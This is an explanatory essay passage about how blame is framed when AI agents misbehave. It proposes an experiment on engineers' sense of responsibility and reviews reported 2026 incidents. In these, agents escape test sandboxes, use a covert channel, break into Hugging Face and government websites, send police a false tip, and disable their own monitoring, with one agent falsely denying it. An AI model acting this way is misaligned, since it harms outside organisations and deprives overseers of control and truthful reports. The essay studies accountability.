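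People who build, test or deploy AI systems would each read a one-page report about the hypothetical deletion of the furniture maker's records. A computer would randomly assign each person one of four versions. The misuse version would open with the dismissed employee's order, and the rogue-system version with the agent's use of the administrator's password. The catastrophe version would open with the similar agents that other companies were connecting to hospital and bank records. The negligence version would open with the engineer who gave the agent access to every folder and the colleague who put off testing the backups. Each version would end by naming its opening subject as the main lesson.

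All four versions should contain the same facts. In the German crash experiment, the largest change came when the researchers not only reworded the story but also added and removed information. If only the negligence version mentioned the untested backups, nobody could tell whether readers had responded to the frame or to that fact.

Participants would then set up an AI agent for a small software project that was actually going to use it. They could accept a default setting that gave the agent access to everything, as the engineer in the story did, or spend ten minutes of their own time selecting only the folders it needed. Recording the choice matters because, as Darley and Latané found, a situation can change what people do without changing what they say they felt.

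Participants would then rate, from 0 to 100, how far it was up to them personally to prevent a similar failure where they worked. They would separately report how much they blamed each party in the story and whether they had taken a similar shortcut in the past year. Being asked about responsibility first might prompt people to take more care, and people who had just taken the shortcut might play down their responsibility. Half of each group should therefore answer the questions first.

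If the argument about framing is right, people who read the negligence version should feel more responsible than those who read the others, and should restrict the agent's access more often. If Bensinger is right that researchers don't recognise themselves in talk of recklessness, readers of the negligence version should blame the engineer in the story more but feel no more responsible themselves. They might also feel more responsible but accept the default as often as everyone else, which would suggest that the feeling didn't change what they did.

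Comparing the four groups would show how the frames differ in their effects, but not whether the negligence frame makes people feel more responsible or the others make them feel less so. That would require a fifth group that read a neutral list of the facts. Testing the structural frame would require a sixth group.

### How many practitioners would it take?

The smaller the effect researchers want to detect, the more participants they need. They usually express an effect as a standardised difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A standardised difference of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The German researchers found an effect of about that size when they made the driver the subject of the story: the driver's share of responsibility rose by 4.6 points, and the standard deviation was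 about 23.5.

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that does not exist. They also usually want 80 percent power, which means that if the effect is real, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. In the standard formula for comparing two groups, these two requirements correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

Each group therefore needs about 390 people, for a total of about 1,570 across four groups. The same number would be enough to detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of people who restrict the agent's access. Comparing the negligence frame with each of the other three would raise the total to about 2,100, using a simple correction for three comparisons. The researchers would also have to recruit some extra people because not everyone reads carefully. Hou and colleagues excluded about 9 percent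 of their responses.

Most surveys of practitioners have been much too small to test whether framing changes their sense of responsibility. The table shows what four earlier surveys could have detected if the researchers had divided their respondents equally among four frames.

| Survey | Respondents | People in each of four groups | Smallest standardised difference detectable with 80 percent power |
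|---|---|---|---|
| Widder and colleagues, software engineers with ethical concerns | 115 | 29 | 0.74 |
| University of Oslo and Peace Research Institute Oslo, developers | 421 | 105 | 0.39 |
| Zhang and colleagues, machine learning researchers | 524 | 131 | 0.35 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers | 4,260 | 1,065 | 0.12 |

Only the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was large enough to detect a small effect, and most of its respondents worked in universities or research organizations. McNamara and colleagues had about 50 professionals in each of two groups, enough to detect a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. Given their result, a large effect of the ethics code is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

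Recruitment might be affordable. McNamara and colleagues paid a research company $4,000 to find their 105 developers, or about $38 each. At that price, 1,570 participants would cost about $60,000, although people who build AI would probably be harder to find and more expensive than software developers in general were in 2018.

A large AI company could also run the experiment on its own staff, much as Grant and Hofmann did in the hospital. After a real failure, it could send different teams different versions of the incident report and count how many engineers reduced their agents' access over the following month. It would have to assign versions by team because colleagues talk. Teammates also tend to behave alike, so each additional member provides less new information. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, each version would have to go to about 530 people instead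 of 390.

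## Who was held responsible when AI companies' agents misbehaved in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases where their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems or took actions on real websites that nobody had asked for. Journalists called the agents "rogue", and critics replied that the word protected the companies. Companies, reporters and officials named different culprits for much the same events. Nobody tested these accounts on randomly chosen engineers, so we can't tell from them how each description affected its readers.

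### What happened, and what the companies blamed

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out, shared what they learned through an improvised channel, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. They had obtained some private data by the time OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19.

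OpenAI partly blamed the models, which had cheated, persisted with tasks that may have been impossible, and adopted one another's goals. It also blamed itself for not running its usual monitoring on these tests, and concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, an internal team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised channel, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know the channel existed.

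On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, and it disclosed a fourth in September. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but "due to a misconfiguration" it could reach the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls it "a failure of operational security" and also identifies two problems with the models' own behaviour. OpenAI also blamed a "testing-environment misconfiguration" for incidents in outside organizations' tests of its models.

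Other cases began with ordinary work. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. After similar cases on American government websites, an OpenAI spokesperson said that most of the activity reviewed so far involved "routine research tasks", and that models often use such sites as authoritative sources. This explanation leaves out who had decided what the agents were allowed to do.

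On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a group of less serious cases, such as Claude working around restrictions to reach data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that one model falsely told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal.

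The loss most like the furniture maker's happened outside the laboratories. In April, an AI agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, meaning the live data the business runs on. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that people are behind any such deletion because people defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and approved its use. In their view, calling the agent "autonomous" seems to explain the failure without identifying anyone responsible for it.

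The table compares the explanations that OpenAI and Anthropic gave.

| Incident | The company's explanation | What it blames |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | The models' actions were "misaligned", safeguards did not cover the tests, and there were "weaknesses in how we responded". | The model, the setting and the process |
| Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests | "A misconfiguration" and "a failure of operational security" | The setting, the process and the model |
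| OpenAI's agents on government websites | "Routine research tasks", and models' habit of consulting official sites | The task and the model |
| Claude's actions on real websites | "Unintended model actions" | The model |

None of these explanations names an employee, which may be fair to the staff. A company can shield its leaders by blaming its engineers, as when Volkswagen blamed a "couple of software engineers", and an engineer may admit more in a report without names. But when OpenAI writes that "we" did not extend safeguards to the tests, it does not explain who made that decision, whether they understood the risk or what else they were trying to achieve. An OpenAI engineer could accept the whole account and still assume that another team was responsible.

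*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, covers the same facts but emphasizes missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. This is close to the negligence frame, although IANS was working from OpenAI's own report.

Some of those affected were angriest about how long the companies took to tell them, a delay that is hard to blame on an agent. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic's model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July, and *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*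 (CBS News) reports that the company notified them on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (The Business Times, October 2026).

### The case against "rogue"

On September 25, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, criticised people for talking about AI agents as if they were human. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson saw such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for results they had caused. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

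Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because he objected to holding a developer responsible for what other people might do with a general-purpose product. The two positions are consistent, because a fake review has a human author, while no customer told OpenAI's agents to break into anything. Ferguson accepts that responsibility can pass from a developer to a malicious user, but not to the machine.

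The comparison with a tool only partly fits, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. When a power saw starts by itself, people ask what is wrong with the saw, as well as who made it and who left it plugged in.

The journalist Eoin Higgins argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that "rogue" implies an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and that nothing known about the recent incidents suggests this. In his account, agents that struggled to collect data used whatever means were available, and OpenAI could have forbidden them to hack. He writes that calling them rogue lets companies escape their responsibility to prevent such attacks.

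Higgins is more convincing about the government websites than about Hugging Face. He infers from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's agents had no relevant restrictions. In the post, Altman mentioned a review of how agents used the internet during training and testing, but he did not say what the agents were forbidden to do. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had blocked internet access and the agents got around the block.

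Journalists have also debated the word "rogue". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, an October column by Anika Collier Navaroli, compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without being shown how, which nobody would call escaping containment. Navaroli recommends the work of the artist Eryk Salvaggio, author of the post "Models Don't Go Rogue", and repeats a warning that the Associated Press gave journalists in September: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The agency advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. In July, though, an Associated Press story by Chan had referred to OpenAI's "rogue models".

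Following the advice would at least put the builders back into accounts of what happened. It is less certain that leaving them out makes readers excuse them, since Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made no noticeable difference to how the public ranked developers' responsibility. There is also little sign that the word "rogue" protected the companies from officials in 2026. Albanese criticised OpenAI while headline writers were blaming its agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that by early October the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. At a US Senate hearing on the attacks with "Rogue AI" in its title, the law professor Paul Ohm still testified that agents' actions are not independent of the people who create them.

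The legal difficulty Ohm described has more to do with intent than with what people call the agent. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If no one at the company meant the agent to break in, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. A civil claim for negligence does not require intent.

None of these critics offers evidence about people who build AI. Higgins and Ferguson worry that the word excuses companies, but a company under investigation can still employ engineers who blame the model.

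### The case for "rogue"

Negligence alone does not easily explain what some agents did after they met a limit. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published some of the agents' written reasoning about their next steps. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and perhaps beyond the scope of its task, but the group continued. Other agents saw the same messages and declined to join in, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Since agents in similar circumstances behaved differently, the missing safeguards are only part of the explanation.

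To test whether Claude had simply believed its instructions, which said that the targets were simulated, Anthropic's researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Claude still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic says the models never strayed from the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and did not try to hide what they had done. It also considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Even so, the misconfiguration explains only how Claude reached real systems, not why it attacked them when it had reason to think they were real.

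Two cases from October are harder to attribute to a wrong setting. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes how two OpenAI agents, while doing routine programming work, weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated ordinary instructions as permission to remove them. One falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, an agent trying too hard to finish its job, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

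An engineer using the negligence frame might reasonably ask why an agent doing a repair was able to switch off security alerts at all. But tightening the agent's permissions would not explain the false denial. A company that treated the whole episode as careless configuration might fix the settings and never investigate why the model behaved that way.

People can still be responsible for such behaviour. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that training then reinforced them. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. The model's tendencies and the missing safeguards together led to the damage, and people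 at OpenAI had a part in both.

The two readings therefore direct attention to different practitioners. If the main failure is that nobody ran the monitors, the people who set up the tests have the most reason to examine what they did, whereas if it is that the model cheats and ignores limits, the researchers who trained it do. Those researchers could recognise their own work in a story about a rogue system, but the word "rogue" obscures the connection when it suggests that the behaviour came from nowhere. OpenAI's preferred term, "misaligned", implies that someone was supposed to align the model.

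The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, but that questions of responsibility become harder when delegating a task turns into losing control of it.

### The worker closest to the crash

Critics of the word "rogue" want people held responsible for what agents do, but the blame may fall on the wrong people. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes most of the blame when it fails. The front of a car is designed to crumple in a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organization behind it.

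A worker can be at fault and still absorb blame that belongs partly to others. The standard example is the 2018 Uber crash. Only the distracted safety driver faced criminal liability, although engineers had disabled the car's emergency brake. The driver's job was to make up for decisions made by people who were nowhere near the car.

Companies that use AI agents may put someone in the driver's position with good intentions. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog essay by SmarterArticles, discusses a panel of 29 experts assembled by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group. Seventy-two percent agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The organizers recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and also governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles sees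 a conflict between these recommendations, because writing one name on a form is much easier than dividing responsibility among everyone who shaped the system.

Suppose the software company in the hypothetical case of the deleted furniture records had used a form that listed the engineer who opened the folders as the agent's owner. Everyone would have known whom to call the morning after the deletion. But the form would not have mentioned the manager who moved the launch forward, the colleague who put off the backup test or the full day it took to set up narrower access. The engineer might well have felt responsible, perhaps more than was fair.

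SmarterArticles also describes interviews with 16 American workers in health care, finance and management who used AI systems at work. In some of these jobs, the system made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it. One finance worker said that although the system decides, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The researchers, Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, concluded that workers remained answerable for decisions they no longer controlled. The interviews cannot show how common this problem is, because the researchers chose the workers as contrasting cases. These workers used AI and did not build it, but an engineer listed as the owner of a model that another company trained would be in a similar position.

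Ferguson's approach could have the same side effect. He said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed records of who authorised each task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits applied. Investigators could use good records to identify the managers who chose those limits, but poor records might show little more than the name of the last employee who clicked "approve".

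Aveling and colleagues' conditions for holding hospital staff accountable suggest that naming an owner is fair only if the owner has the power to do the job. One of OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident comes close to meeting this condition. Staff who receive one of its most serious monitoring alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives particular people both a duty and the power to carry it out, which should also reduce the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané observed. A responder would become a crumple zone if they were penalized for pausing an expensive training run, or if OpenAI blamed them for a danger built in months earlier.

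### What the engineers themselves said

There is very little public evidence of how engineers at these companies saw their own part in the incidents. The companies' reports use "we", and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case lists OpenAI as its author. OpenAI concedes there that the incident "should never have occurred", but that admission does not show whether any individual felt responsible.

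Senior staff have made a few comments of their own. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that when his team investigated in early July, "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms". Altman, responding to complaints about disclosure, wrote that OpenAI had not published its findings about agents' internet use as fast as it would have liked. In these comments, neither man described a shortcut he had taken.

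The most useful views would come from the internal team that saw the warning signs in late May. OpenAI does not say in its summary whether they thought the behaviour was harmless, assumed another team was handling it, or tried to raise the alarm and failed. Each possibility would affect the argument about framing differently. If they had seen so much minor cheating by models that this looked routine, their case would resemble the normalization of deviance at NASA. If they reported it and nobody responded, they may have felt responsible all along. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which suggests it considers the process at least partly at fault.

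The internal documents that have become public in the Medicare case show more about officials than about AI companies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts to trace delays and worries within the Australian government.

A dispute at OpenAI in October concerned what safety researchers owe to people outside the company. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner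 of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

There is too little public information to determine who is right. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, but the reports do not establish that the firings were connected to that investigation. Korbak's remark is still one of the few public statements in which a researcher at an AI company describes a safety-related duty as part of their own role. However, it concerns a duty to inform outsiders, not the causes of an incident.

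The firings may also affect how much evidence emerges in future. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, colleagues who feel responsible for a failure might keep quiet about it, as many hospital staff did when they feared for their reputations or licences. Anyone surveying staff inside the company could then mistake their caution for indifference.

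Lawyers may obtain the first detailed personal accounts. In late October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The testimony could establish who knew what, and when, but witnesses whose employer is under investigation have strong reasons to choose their words carefully. The trainee doctors in Wu and colleagues' study described their worst mistakes in an anonymous questionnaire, but no one has published a comparable study of the engineers who worked on these agents.
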